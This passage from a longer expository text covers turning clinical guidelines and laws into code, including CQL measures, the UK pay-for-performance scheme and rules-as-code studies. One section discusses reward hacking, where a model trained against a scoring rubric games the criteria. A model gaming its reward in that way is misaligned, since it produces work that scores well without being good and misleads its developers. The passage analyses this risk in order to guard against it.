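|---|---|---|---|
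| PROforma | Actions, enquiries, decisions, plans | Arguments for and against each candidate | 22 |
| Asbru | Nested plans on a time axis | Conditions on each plan, with confirmation by the user if required | 20 |
| GLIF | Flowchart of steps | Conditions that rule options in or out | 17 |
| EON | Flowchart with patient scenarios | Selection of one or more paths | 11 |

Some of the patterns may rarely occur in clinical work, so a language with a higher total is not necessarily better for medicine. The individual gaps are more informative. A cancer protocol, for example, might permit surgery only if drugs are unsuitable or have failed. Of the four languages, only PROforma could directly make a task available at one stage of a process and withdraw it later. The definitions of GLIF and EON did not specify what happens to tasks that are still running when parallel branches rejoin, so two programmers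 could implement the same GLIF guideline correctly and produce software that behaves differently.

The medical languages offered little that business software lacked, although Mulyar and colleagues had expected them to be more flexible because care is less predictable than office work. The researchers suggested that medicine might use general workflow tools. One such tool, FLOWer, shows a recommended next step but lets the user carry out or repeat any task on the list, which would suit a doctor who thinks the guideline's writers had not considered a patient like hers.

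### Six models of the same two guidelines

*Comparing computer-interpretable guideline models* (Peleg, Tu and colleagues, 2003) compared the competing languages Asbru, EON, GLIF, GUIDE, PRODIGY and PROforma. Members of the groups that had created these languages encoded parts of two American guidelines, one on chronic cough and one on high blood pressure. The researchers compared the results under eight headings.

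The study's companion website, *CIG Comparison*, divides the headings into two groups of four. One group concerns the guideline itself: how it organises plans, represents goals, represents actions and models decisions. The other concerns the link to patient data: the language for writing conditions, the interpretation of raw data, the model of medical concepts and the model of the patient's record.

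Peleg and colleagues found consensus on all four headings that concern data, and on the organisation of plans. The models differed most in how they represented decisions, goals and medical actions, and in whether they used scenarios, which are descriptions of typical patient states. The groups therefore broadly agreed on how to connect a guideline to a record and arrange its steps, but not on what a clinical decision is. PROforma treats a decision as a balance of arguments, while a simpler model might treat it as a test with a yes-or-no answer. The guideline's text does not specify which is right, so an encoder who picks a language also adopts its view of how doctors decide.

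The comparison's design favoured the languages, because each group worked with its own model and knew it well. It also could not measure how much two people would differ when encoding the same guideline in the same language. Agreement on a common type of record model did not mean that hospitals stored their data in the same way, so the curly braces problem remained in languages that no longer used the braces. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review from 2026, describes a later tool called KDOM, which generates database queries to connect the terms in a GLIF guideline to a particular hospital's records.

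De Clercq, Kaiser and Hasman later reviewed Arden, GLIF, PROforma, Asbru and EON and reported that the field still had no accepted standard model or language.

In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) describe using PROforma, one of these languages, to build a system for six British pharmacies. Pharmacists would measure the blood pressure of patients already on treatment, and the plan was to invite 250 of them. The program advised the pharmacist to refer the patient urgently or to repeat the measurement in two, four or eight weeks, and it alerted the family doctor if the medication needed changing.

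PROforma could express all the clinical reasoning the project needed, but the team found its diagrams inconvenient for discussing the guideline with colleagues. They drew the guideline in UML, a general notation for software design, and then translated the drawings into PROforma, which added a step where the meaning could change. Before the encoding began, the lead clinician had written a customised version of the British Hypertension Society's guideline. While discussing that version, the team found ambiguities that needed further clinical input.

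Sutton and colleagues deliberately left some of the published guideline's decisions out of the program. If a patient needed more than one drug, the program did not choose the second. They say they could have encoded that choice in the language, but thought doctors and others would trust the system more if it left the detailed decisions to the doctor.

### What the guideline's text leaves open

Sutton's team needed clinical advice because the text was ambiguous, a problem that a better programming language would not have solved. If such ambiguity is common, two careful people are likely to write different programs from the same text.

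Patel, Allen and colleagues (1998), in *Representing Clinical Guidelines in GLIF*, studied how people translate guidelines into GLIF. Participants at three sites encoded a guideline on encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function, individually and together. *Does GEM encoding clinical practice guidelines improve the quality of knowledge bases* cites work with GLIF in which different people's encodings of a guideline varied. It attributes such variation to the encoders' experience, competence and medical expertise, since each encoder has to interpret the text before formalising it. A doctor may unknowingly fill a gap in the guideline from clinical knowledge, while a programmer may reproduce the gap.

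In a follow-up study, *Analysis of the process of encoding guidelines*, Patel, Branch and colleagues filmed two medical informaticians as they encoded two guidelines in an older and a newer version of GLIF. A recording can show where an encoder hesitates or makes an assumption, which can't be seen in the finished program. With only two encoders, the study could not separate the effect of the language from the habits of the person using it.

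One proposed remedy was to add an intermediate stage between the prose and the program. With the Guideline Elements Model (GEM), an encoder can tag phrases in a guideline's text as conditions or recommended actions before writing any rules. According to the 2026 scoping review, GEM led to rule bases that covered more clinical situations than manually created ones. Wider coverage is useful, but it doesn't show that encoders would agree, since even rules that cover every patient can reflect one encoder's reading of an ambiguous phrase.

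Codish and Shiffman (2005), in *A Model of Ambiguity and Vagueness in Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*, complained that people had not properly distinguished or classified ambiguous and vague phrases, even though resolving them is an essential step in computerising a guideline. In ordinary usage, an ambiguous phrase has two or more distinct meanings. "Refer patients with diabetes and kidney disease or heart failure" could include everyone with heart failure, or only those who also have diabetes. A vague phrase, such as "stable" kidney function, has one meaning with an uncertain boundary.

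Ambiguity and vagueness require different remedies from a programmer. If a sentence is ambiguous, its writers probably meant one of the readings, and the programmer can ask them which. If it is vague, they may never have had a boundary in mind, so asking for one amounts to asking them to make new policy. They may also have disagreed about the boundary and chosen the vague word because everyone could accept it.

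Vague wording causes problems even without a computer. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites research by Grol and colleagues, who found that Dutch family doctors followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67%. Clear recommendations may tend to concern simpler decisions, so this comparison does not prove that rewriting a vague recommendation would double its use. An experiment with written cases of back pain gives more direct evidence. Specific guidelines led to more appropriate orders for electrodiagnostic tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, than vague guidelines did.

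Making a recommendation easier to read can also make it harder to program. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, a checklist for guideline writers, advises using no more than three items or conditions in a recommendation if possible. Short recommendations help busy doctors, who can supply the obvious exceptions themselves, but a program needs those exceptions written out.

### How strong is "should"?

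After specifying the patient and the action, a programmer still has to decide how strongly to recommend the action. Guidelines express this strength mostly through verbs. A survey presented in CDC slides on writing recommendations tested how readers interpret them. Researchers invited all 1,332 people registered for the 2008 conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and received 445 responses. Participants read a clinical scenario with recommendations that used 12 different terms, such as "must", "should" and "may". For each term, they used a slider from 0 (no obligation) to 100 (full obligation) to rate how much obligation they thought the guideline's writers intended.

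"Must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. The other terms, including "should", fell in between, but their ranges were wide and overlapped, so they did not mark distinct levels.

About two-thirds of those invited did not respond, and only 30% of those who did said they provided health care. However, 57% of the respondents had helped to develop guidelines. If even they could not agree on how much obligation "should" conveys, a programmer has no reliable way to decide whether the word calls for blocking a prescription, showing a warning or adding a note that the doctor can ignore.

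Some phrases are even harder to encode. The CDC slides give examples from vaccine recommendations, such as "some experts prefer", "some experts consider" and "experts differ in opinion". A reader learns from these that the evidence is thin and that either course is defensible. A condition-action rule can only fire or not fire, and neither outcome conveys that information.

Richard Shiffman's group tried to address these problems while the guideline was still being written. Healthcare Innovation's *Translating Clinical Guidelines into Decision Support Rules* describes templates in which guideline developers specify under what circumstances, who ought to do what to whom, with what level of obligation, and how and why. A panel that specifies all of this has done much of the work that would otherwise fall to a programmer, who lacks the panel's authority.

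The templates cannot help a panel that has not decided what to recommend. *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, notes that guideline writers disagree about how often they expect readers to act on a given wording. It concludes that better wording will not solve the problem when the evidence supports only a weak recommendation, and suggests describing the patients whom a treatment is most likely to help. For metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, a panel would have to specify which patients should stay on the drug, a decision the FDA left to the prescriber.

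## Clinical Quality Language and rules that score clinicians, 2004 to today

Arden modules and guideline programs advised doctors while they treated patients. Health authorities and insurers also run encoded rules over thousands of records afterwards to count how often doctors did what a guideline recommends. Rules used this way are called quality measures. The UK has paid family doctors according to such measures since 2004, so there are two decades of evidence on what happens when people are rewarded for meeting an encoded standard.

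### One language for advice and measurement

For years, programmers in the United States wrote rules for advising clinicians and rules for measuring care in separate formats. They encoded the same medical knowledge twice and connected each hospital's data twice, according to HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1 STU 3 (1.3)*. HL7's solution was Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a language for querying patient records. The same query can run on one patient's record during an appointment or on every patient's record at the end of the year.

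The clause that rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 looks roughly like this in CQL. The code follows the pattern in MITRE's *Clinical Quality Language Technical Example*, a tutorial from an American non-profit research organisation:

```
library MetforminSafety
using FHIR version '4.0.1'

valueset "eGFR Test": '...'
valueset "Metformin Products": '...'

context Patient

define "Most Recent eGFR":
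  Last([Observation: "eGFR Test"] R sort by issued)

define "On Metformin":
  exists ([MedicationRequest: "Metformin Products"] M
    where M.status = 'active')

define "Metformin Contraindicated":
  "On Metformin"
    and "Most Recent eGFR".value < 30 'mL/min/{1.73_m2}'
```

The expressions in square brackets fetch records of one type, here test results and prescriptions. Each `define` names a question, and later questions can use that name. HL7 wants clinicians to be able to read and write this text, though it concedes that some training in programming and databases helps. A translator program converts the text into the Expression Logical Model (ELM), a tree of operations that hospital software can run without interpreting the text.

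The two `valueset` lines handle much of the data binding. A value set is a list of codes, kept outside the program, that together define a clinical term. "Metformin Products" would list the code for every tablet that contains metformin, including combinations such as Janumet and Synjardy. In Arden, each hospital had to decide what went inside the curly braces. With a value set, one group decides which products count as metformin, and anyone can inspect the list. Somebody has to keep the list current, because the program will miss patients on a new combination tablet, without warning, until the tablet's code is added.

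The `using` line names the data model, which specifies the fields in a test result or prescription. CQL works with any data model that has a suitable description. This example uses FHIR, so hospitals still have to map their local codes to the shared lists.

A value set can also hide a much larger gap between a term and the data. The main example in HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* is a measure of how many sexually active women aged 16 to 24 had a chlamydia test during the year. HL7's simplified code infers sexual activity from diagnoses such as genital herpes and from orders for pregnancy tests or Pap smears. It would include a woman whose surgeon ordered a routine pregnancy test before an operation, and miss one who has never discussed sex with a doctor. HL7 says it chose the example to teach the language, not to defend this way of identifying patients. The measure itself is real,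 and NCQA, the American non-profit that owns it, gives a 2026 version in its *dQM QICore Content Implementation Guide*.

### The metformin rule as a measure

A typical measure reports a proportion, so its author has to define who counts and what counts as success. HL7's *Quality Measure Implementation Guide* names the usual parts. The initial population is everyone the measure might concern, and the denominator is the group that it scores. Exclusions remove patients for whom the score would be unfair, and the numerator is the patients who received the recommended care. With the same value sets, the metformin clause could become:

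```
parameter "Measurement Period" Interval<DateTime>

define "First Low eGFR":
  First([Observation: "eGFR Test"] R
    where R.issued during "Measurement Period"
      and R.value < 30 'mL/min/{1.73_m2}'
    sort by issued)

define "Initial Population":
  AgeInYears() >= 18 and "First Low eGFR" is not null

define "Denominator":
  exists ([MedicationRequest: "Metformin Products"] M
    where M.authoredOn 90 days or less before
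      "First Low eGFR".issued)

define "Denominator Exclusions":
  exists ([Encounter: "Hospice Care"] H
    where H.period overlaps "Measurement Period")

define "Numerator":
  not exists ([MedicationRequest: "Metformin Products"] M
    where M.authoredOn after "First Low eGFR".issued)
```

Suppose 200 adults had an eGFR below 30 during the year, and 40 of them had a metformin prescription from the previous 90 days. Four of the 40 were in hospice care, which leaves 36. If 27 of those received no further prescription, the score is 75%.

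Some of the 27 patients counted as successes may have received poor care. A patient with months of tablets at home, whose doctor never looked at the result, passes because nobody wrote a new prescription. The other nine may include patients who received good care, such as one whose eGFR dropped to 28 during a severe stomach infection and recovered to 70, after which the doctor sensibly restarted the drug. The FDA's text does not mention 90 days, hospice care or new prescriptions, so the measure's developer had to choose those criteria.

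The clause on weighing benefits and risks is harder to measure because software cannot directly detect whether a doctor has weighed them. A measure would have to count entries in the record stating that she had.

HL7 converts its chlamydia measure into a reminder for doctors to show how much logic measures and reminders can share. Both use the same definitions of the test and of sexual activity, but the reminder has to find women who have not had a test and have none planned. It also has to check whether the doctor or the patient has already decided against a test, because a reminder would then interrupt the doctor needlessly. Many quality measures have no such check. HL7 attributes this largely to the lack of a standard way to record the reasons for such decisions, and its own example uses "TBD" as the identifier for the value set of those reasons.

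### From prose to code in layers

The *Computable Guidelines Presentation* from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) estimates that programmers turn a guideline into tens or hundreds of separate decision-support rules. Each programmer has to interpret the same vague words. The presentation divides the conversion into four levels of knowledge, from prose to running software, so that organisations can share more of the work.

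MITRE's tutorial takes one sentence through the levels. The sentence describes adults who had an outpatient visit and have elevated HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Before writing any code, the author restates it as a list of conditions, which raises questions such as whether a video call counts as an outpatient visit and whether one high result is enough if a later one is normal. MITRE decides to use a list of visit codes, the most recent result and a threshold of 6.5%. A doctor can check those decisions in the list of conditions without reading CQL.

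WHO's SMART Guidelines apply the same idea to its own recommendations, so that countries can build them into their health software. WHO uses five layers, the first four of which match the levels in the slides. WHO's *SMART Guidelines Starter Kit* sets out who is responsible for compliance:

| Layer | What it contains | How WHO checks it |
|---|---|---|
| L1, narrative | The guideline in prose | WHO publishes it |
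| L2, semi-structured | A Digital Adaptation Kit, with recommendations, typical users and scenarios | Authors follow WHO's procedures |
| L3, structured | Machine-readable rules and data definitions | Authors follow WHO's procedures, and WHO is developing test plans |
| L4, executable | Software in use in a clinic | Its makers attest that it complies |

WHO does not certify the L4 software, so the layer closest to patients has the weakest outside check. The procedures are also still changing. WHO released version 2.0.0 in November 2024 and invites corrections from authors. WHO's *SMART Base* (2026) includes an August 2026 draft that lists the skills needed to review a narrative guideline before converting it.

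In 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a programme called Adapting Clinical Guidelines for the Digital Age. Its main proposal was to write a guideline's prose and code together. In its *Integrated Process Model Tables*, the guideline panel drafts its recommendations at the same stage as informatics staff prepare the semi-structured version and test the code. A programmer who needs to know what "stable" kidney function means can therefore ask the panel, which has the authority to answer, while it is still meeting. Under the older arrangement, the panel had usually published its recommendations and disbanded by the time such questions came up.

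The programme's web page, CDC's *Adapting Clinical Guidelines for the Digital Age*, is now archived, but other organisations have adopted the programme's methods. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a technical guide to writing computable guidelines, grew out of the CDC and WHO projects. *Development of computable guidelines* extends a checklist that guideline panels already use, building on the CDC's work. But the eCQI Resource Center's *Levels of knowledge representation for CPG*, a page on a US government site, warns that people may still interpret knowledge subjectively at the third level, even though it is already in code.

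CQL is in routine use for measurement. The US agency that runs Medicare released its draft measures for 2027 in December 2025 and gave software companies two weeks to report errors, according to the eCQI Resource Center. This testing is more likely to find code that fails to run than a measure that rewards the wrong care. HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* (2026) introduced version 2.0.0 of the language for trial use in July 2026.

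### Language models as encoders

Language models could do much of this conversion if their mistakes were rare or easy to find. In an early test, *Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance* (2024) had models translate insurance policies into three programming languages, and they had the most trouble with CQL's syntax. They left out the code definitions and the line that limits a query to one patient, and in one case wrote "expression" where CQL requires "define". The paper suggests that the models had seen too little CQL in training. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

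*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test, which used a different language. Claude Opus 4.5 converted British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programs, which consist of logical rules much like those of the British Nationality Act program. The model listed the medical terms, defined the relations between them, and then wrote 96 rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the guideline's wording, judged most of the translations correct, and found few invented details.

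The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 fictional patient cases that oncologists wrote. The output had an F1 score of 82.5% against recommendations that clinicians validated. F1 combines the share of the program's recommendations that were right with the share of the right recommendations that it made. The figure is only a rough guide because the test covered 20 patients and one disease. The model also had to extract the facts from each patient's description, so some of the errors may come from misreading the case and not from the rules.

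The most common fault was a missing detail. A rule might recommend a scan but omit the word "urgent", or call for surveillance without naming the disease. Unlike a syntax error, this kind of omission doesn't stop the rule from running, so a reviewer will find it only by comparing the rule with the guideline.

A language model can also help CQL read the record. Reasons for not prescribing a drug are often in a doctor's notes, which ordinary CQL cannot interpret. In *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026) modified the software that runs CQL to pass a yes-or-no question about the notes to a language model. Two models answered with 72% and 93% accuracy in a feasibility test. The language model has the same role as a judge model used in AI training. If it misreads a note, the rule will give a wrong answer even though the rest of its logic is exact.

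### Paying doctors by indicator

In April 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which paid general practices, the small firms through which most British family doctors work, for meeting targets on indicators such as the proportion of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was below a set level. The QOF began with 66 clinical indicators, plus others on matters such as how the practice was run.

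The list of indicators was in form a rubric. Practices earned points for each indicator, and the government converted the points into money, adjusting for the number of patients and how common each disease was among them. *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?* reports that the clinical indicators offered up to 550 points, worth £75 each in the first year and £125 in the second, so an average practice could earn at most £41,250 and then £68,750 from them. The whole scheme accounted for 20% to 25% of a practice's income.

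In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. British care was already improving before 2004, so a simple comparison of before and after would give the payments too much credit. The reviewers instead estimated where each indicator would have been if its earlier trend had continued, and compared that with what practices recorded. Eleven studies had enough data for this. The table shows the median difference in percentage points:

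| Type of care | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, all indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Rewarded, complex tasks such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 |
| Rewarded, results such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The payments worked quickly, especially for tasks that required special arrangements by a practice, but after three years most of the gain over the earlier trend had gone. This comparison may understate the effect, because practices already near 100% had little room to improve. The earlier trend also might not have continued without the payments.

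The decline in unrewarded care is small and comes from 19 indicators in a single study. It was larger, at 4.3 points, for simple tasks such as taking a measurement. Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care. In some other studies, practices improved the same activity for patients whom the payments did not cover. Ho and colleagues still think that practices with limited time probably neglected unrewarded work more widely than the data show.

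All these figures describe what doctors recorded. Under the scheme, a practice that did not record a patient's blood pressure missed the target for that patient, so better record-keeping could raise its score without changing anyone's health. Ho and colleagues also cite evidence of gaming. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings from the rest of the year, and clustered at the target.

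Doctors could meet some indicators without gaming them or providing useful care. *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?* points out that doctors could meet the targets for advising patients against smoking without giving any useful advice. A metformin measure that counted recorded assessments of benefit and risk would have the same weakness.

Evidence that the scheme improved health is mixed. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by about 8% for conditions in the scheme, relative to other admissions, although other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted did not fall faster than in comparable countries.

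Doctors disagreed about the scheme. *A pay for performance scheme in primary care*, which brings together interview studies, quotes one who thought it had raised standards and narrowed health inequalities. Another described a contest with the government over income: "we're trying to get as much money out of them as we can."

The government removed many of the indicators in 2014, and Scotland abandoned the payments in 2016. England kept the scheme, but some of its newer payments are for taking part in quality-improvement projects and set no target for each disease. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of the 36 practices in Tower Hamlets, in east London, left the QOF when local health officials offered them a more holistic scheme with no loss of money.

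### Exception reporting

The designers of the QOF knew that its targets would not suit every patient, so they let practices remove a patient from an indicator's denominator and record the reason, a procedure called exception reporting. Accepted reasons included a patient's informed refusal, repeated failure to respond to invitations, terminal illness or extreme frailty, and a bad reaction to the drug. A doctor who thought that lowering a frail 90-year-old woman's blood pressure further would make her fall could therefore leave it alone without losing money.

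An exclusion in CQL covers only circumstances that the measure's developers foresaw. Exception reporting let doctors exclude a patient on their own judgment, sometimes for reasons that no guideline mentioned. It also gave practices a way to raise their scores by removing difficult patients. Tim Doran and colleagues examined the first year of the scheme in *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (2006) and found that most practices did not remove large numbers of patients. The typical practice excepted about 6%, and about 1% of practices excepted more than 15%. The researchers could not tell whether the practices with high rates had good clinical reasons.

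### One patient with five diseases

Exceptions handle a single recommendation that does not fit a patient. A harder problem arises when every recommendation fits but the combination is bad. Cynthia Boyd and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (2005). They applied the relevant American guidelines, as a conscientious doctor might, to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that makes breathing difficult.

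She would have needed 12 medicines, at a cost of $406 a month, and a demanding routine of diet, exercise and monitoring. Treatment for one of her diseases could make another worse. Anti-inflammatory drugs for painful joints, for example, can raise blood pressure. Most of the guidelines did not cover patients with several diseases, and few included guidance on how to account for the patient's preferences.

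Boyd and colleagues warned that paying doctors to follow such guidelines could make the care of these patients worse. The same objection applies to a computer that runs each guideline as a separate program. Each program could be correct about its own disease, but none would contain a rule about how many tablets one person can manage. A reward that added up the points from all five guidelines would score the plan with 12 medicines highest. A good doctor would probably ask the woman what bothered her most and drop some of the drugs, which would lower the score.

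### Doctors and models under a measure

The QOF is a useful precedent for training a model against a professional standard because both award points based on a written proxy for good work. It shows that a measure can quickly improve performance on the tasks it covers, and that some of the improvement may exist only in the record. But doctors and models differ in important ways.

The payments were at most a quarter of a practice's income, and doctors had other reasons to do good work. They had years of training, legal and ethical duties, and patients who came back to complain. They also knew what the indicators were for and could recognise when a target was wrong for a case. A model starts with what it learned in earlier training, and the penalty for moving away from its reference copy helps to preserve that. Otherwise, the algorithm responds only to the score. Unless the developer builds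 an equivalent of exception reporting into the reward, a model that correctly judges that a criterion does not suit a patient loses points for acting on that judgment. Reward hacking is therefore likely to be a greater danger for a model than gaming was for these doctors.

The effects of payments and training also differ in how long they last. British doctors recorded less of the rewarded care once the payments stopped, which suggests that the money had changed what they did more than what they believed or knew how to do. Training changes a model's parameters, so its new behavior, good or bad, persists after the rewards end. The analogy with unrewarded care is also weak, because practices neglected that care partly for lack of time. A model doesn't have that constraint, though training it on one kind of question can change its answers to others.

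Independent evaluation is easier for developers than for governments. Ho and colleagues recommend evaluating payment schemes with measurements that don't rely on the data doctors submit for payment. In a health service, this means auditing thousands of practices. A developer can pause training, give a few hundred answers to clinicians who have not seen the scoring criteria, and ask them whether the answers have improved.

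## Rules as code in government, 2018 to today

Governments also write standards that other people have to turn into software. In 2018 a team of New Zealand officials spent three weeks trying to code two statutes, one on rebates for low-income ratepayers and one on employees' holidays. The team, which included legislative drafters, policy specialists and software developers, concluded that the work was feasible but difficult when the law was not written with computers in mind.

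The project, called Better Rules, inspired similar efforts in other countries under the name "rules as code". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, explained the idea to public servants in its 2020 primer *Cracking the Code*.

### Coding a law and drafting in code

"Rules as code" can mean a coded version of rules that already exist. Such versions are common, because any company that sells payroll or tax software has to translate the law into a program. The OECD is more interested in a second meaning, a new way of making rules in which a government drafts the legal text and the code together and publishes both as official versions. Businesses could then load the government's code instead of each writing their own. The OECD acknowledged that this fuller approach was less tested, and the early projects mostly coded existing law.

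People in the field still use "rules as code" in different ways, and COHUBICOL found no settled consensus on what it is or ought to be. *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion* (Soni and Adithya, 2025) reports that Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter who leads Jersey's Computer-Readable Legislation Project, favours introducing rules as code in small steps.

The two meanings have different consequences for vague words. A programmer coding an old statute has to guess what the drafters meant or leave the question open, while one working alongside the drafters can ask them, as CDC's programme allowed for clinical guidelines. But the drafters may then start to write for the computer. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) warn of a push towards strict categories and precise rules in place of wording that leaves room for discretion. A council that wanted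 its park rule to run on a computer might replace "vehicle" with a list of machines. The code would match the text perfectly, but only because the council had already removed the room for judgment.

### Three ways to write an exception

Suppose a law gives tenants an allowance of 20% of their rent, but gives nothing to people who rent from their parents. OpenFisca, an open-source platform developed in France, treats a rule like this as a calculation:

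```
class rent_allowance(Variable):
    value_type = float
    entity = Person
    definition_period = MONTH

    def formula(person, period, parameters):
        rent = person("rent", period)
        rate = parameters(period).rent_allowance_rate
        from_parents = person("rents_from_parents", period)
        return rent * rate * not_(from_parents)
```

The formula looks up the tenant's rent, the rate in force that month, and whether the landlord is a parent. The last line multiplies the allowance by 0 for people who rent from their parents and by 1 for everyone else. A separate file lists the rates with their dates, so the program can also work out the allowance for a month two years ago. Officials can change the rate and run the formula over thousands of households to estimate what a reform would cost.

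This works well for tax and benefits, but it builds the exception into the calculation. If Parliament later raises the allowance to 30% for disabled tenants, the programmer has to rewrite the last line and, in doing so, decides what a disabled tenant who rents from her parents will receive, perhaps without noticing that the law doesn't cover her case.

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed a language that keeps exceptions separate, which they describe in *Catala* (2021). The programmer writes each piece of code directly beneath the paragraph of law it represents:

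```
scope RentAllowance:
  definition allowance equals rent * 20%

scope RentAllowance:
  exception definition allowance
  under condition rents_from_parents
  consequence equals $0

scope RentAllowance:
  exception definition allowance
  under condition disabled
  consequence equals rent * 30%
```

The first block sets the default, and each of the others replaces it when its condition holds. A disabled tenant who rents from her parents meets both conditions, so the program reports a conflict instead of choosing an answer. Someone then has to determine which exception prevails and write that into the code.

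The layout should also help lawyers check the code against the text. In a small user study, Catala's designers planted a bug in code and asked lawyers whether they could certify that the code followed the law exactly. The designers report that the lawyers received the format fairly well, but concede that the study lacked scientific rigour.

OpenFisca and Catala are built around working out values, but many laws impose duties. Defeasible deontic logic is a formal system designed for them. "Deontic" means that it represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" means that one rule can defeat another's conclusion. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, give the example of a rule that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. In Turnip, a programming language based on this logic, the rule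 would look roughly like this:

```
general:   atTrafficLights => [F] uTurn
exception: permissionSign  => [P] uTurn
exception >> general
```

`[F]` means "forbidden" and `[P]` means "permitted". The last line makes the exception stronger than the general rule. At lights with no sign, only the general rule applies, so the program concludes that the law forbids a U-turn. At lights with a sign, both rules apply and the exception overrides the general rule. Without the last line, the two conclusions would conflict and the program would reach neither.

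If a driver makes an illegal U-turn, the program can record that the turn happened and that the law forbade it, without contradiction. A coder can also add a second obligation, such as paying a fine, that takes effect only when someone breaks the first.

### Three people code the Copyright Act

Two people may write different exceptions even in a language that handles exceptions well. Witt and colleagues tested this in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on coding Australian law. In each of two weeks, they had up to seven and a half hours to translate sections of the Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip.

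In the first week, the coders wrote code for four exceptions to copyright infringement, which allow "fair dealing" with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They worked separately and could not communicate. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on names for key legal terms and put them in a shared file. They then separately coded three other sections, on the nature of copyright, the works it protects and how people infringe it.

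Turnip calls a statement that can be true or false, such as "the purpose is research or study", an atom. The researchers' software compared the text of each pair of participants' atoms, and then of their rules, using this measure:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of items the two coders share}}{\text{average number of items per coder}}$$

If one coder wrote 60 atoms, another wrote 40, and 10 of them matched, the similarity would be 10 divided by 50, or 20%. The researchers averaged the results for the three pairs, then cleaned the files by hand and measured again. Cleaning meant putting names into a standard style, removing words such as "the", changing verbs to the present tense and repairing rules that would not run.

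| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Witt and colleagues at one point describe the rise from 4.27% to 57.64% as an increase in the similarity of the encoded rules, but the figures are for atoms, the terms used in the rules. Agreement on terms was bound to rise after the participants wrote a shared list of them, but the list did almost nothing to make their submitted rules match. Even after cleaning, most of the second week's rules had no match, although the participants were colleagues with similar training.

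The study had only three participants. They coded different sections each week, so the second week's sections may have been easier to code consistently. The measure also compares the encodings' wording, not their results. A more useful test would run all three encodings on the same disputes and count how often they disagreed about who had infringed. Witt and colleagues did only preliminary testing, against selected court cases.

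### Notation and interpretation

Some of the mismatches were only differences in notation. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another writes one rule for A and one for B. The two versions always give the same answer, but the software counts them as different.

Other choices that look like notation may affect the outcome. One clause gives copyright owners control over the commercial rental of sound recordings of a work, unless the work is a computer program. The first participant wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. The second wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a line that ranks the exception higher. Witt and colleagues regard both as technically sound. But under the proof rules that Cristani and colleagues set out for this logic, a rule applies only once its conditions have been established. If nobody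 has recorded whether the work is a computer program, the first version does not grant the right, while the second grants it by default. The choice therefore determines who has to prove whether the work is a computer program, though the participants may have seen it as a question of style.

The participants also differed in how finely they divided the text. The first made "research or study" one atom, while the third split it into eight narrower ones. An Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was "research" and whether it was "study", so Witt and colleagues thought the single atom risked departing from the law as the courts read it.

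The clearest disagreement about meaning was over the word "shall". The section on research lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two participants coded these as obligations, but the first participant coded them as plain statements, which removed the duty to consider them. Of the rules the article prints for this list, only the second participant's include how substantial the copied part is, though the others may have coded it elsewhere.

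The participants added an asterisk to the atom's description for vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment", to show that a person has to decide. The British Nationality Act program handled "good character" in a similar way.

Australian courts ultimately decide what a statute means, but they rule only on real disputes and cannot advise a programmer in advance. Witt and colleagues therefore regard any encoding as one interpretation of the law. The OECD, by contrast, wants coded rules to correspond one-to-one with the original text. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) encoded an Australian statute on how companies design and distribute financial products. They note that people long treated legal coding largely as literal translation and that recent research questions the value of this approach.

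### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Witt's participants all had legal training. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when computer scientists do the coding. They recruited 19 computer scientists, who were students or recent graduates, and six law students. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asked users about their debts and told them whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code applied.

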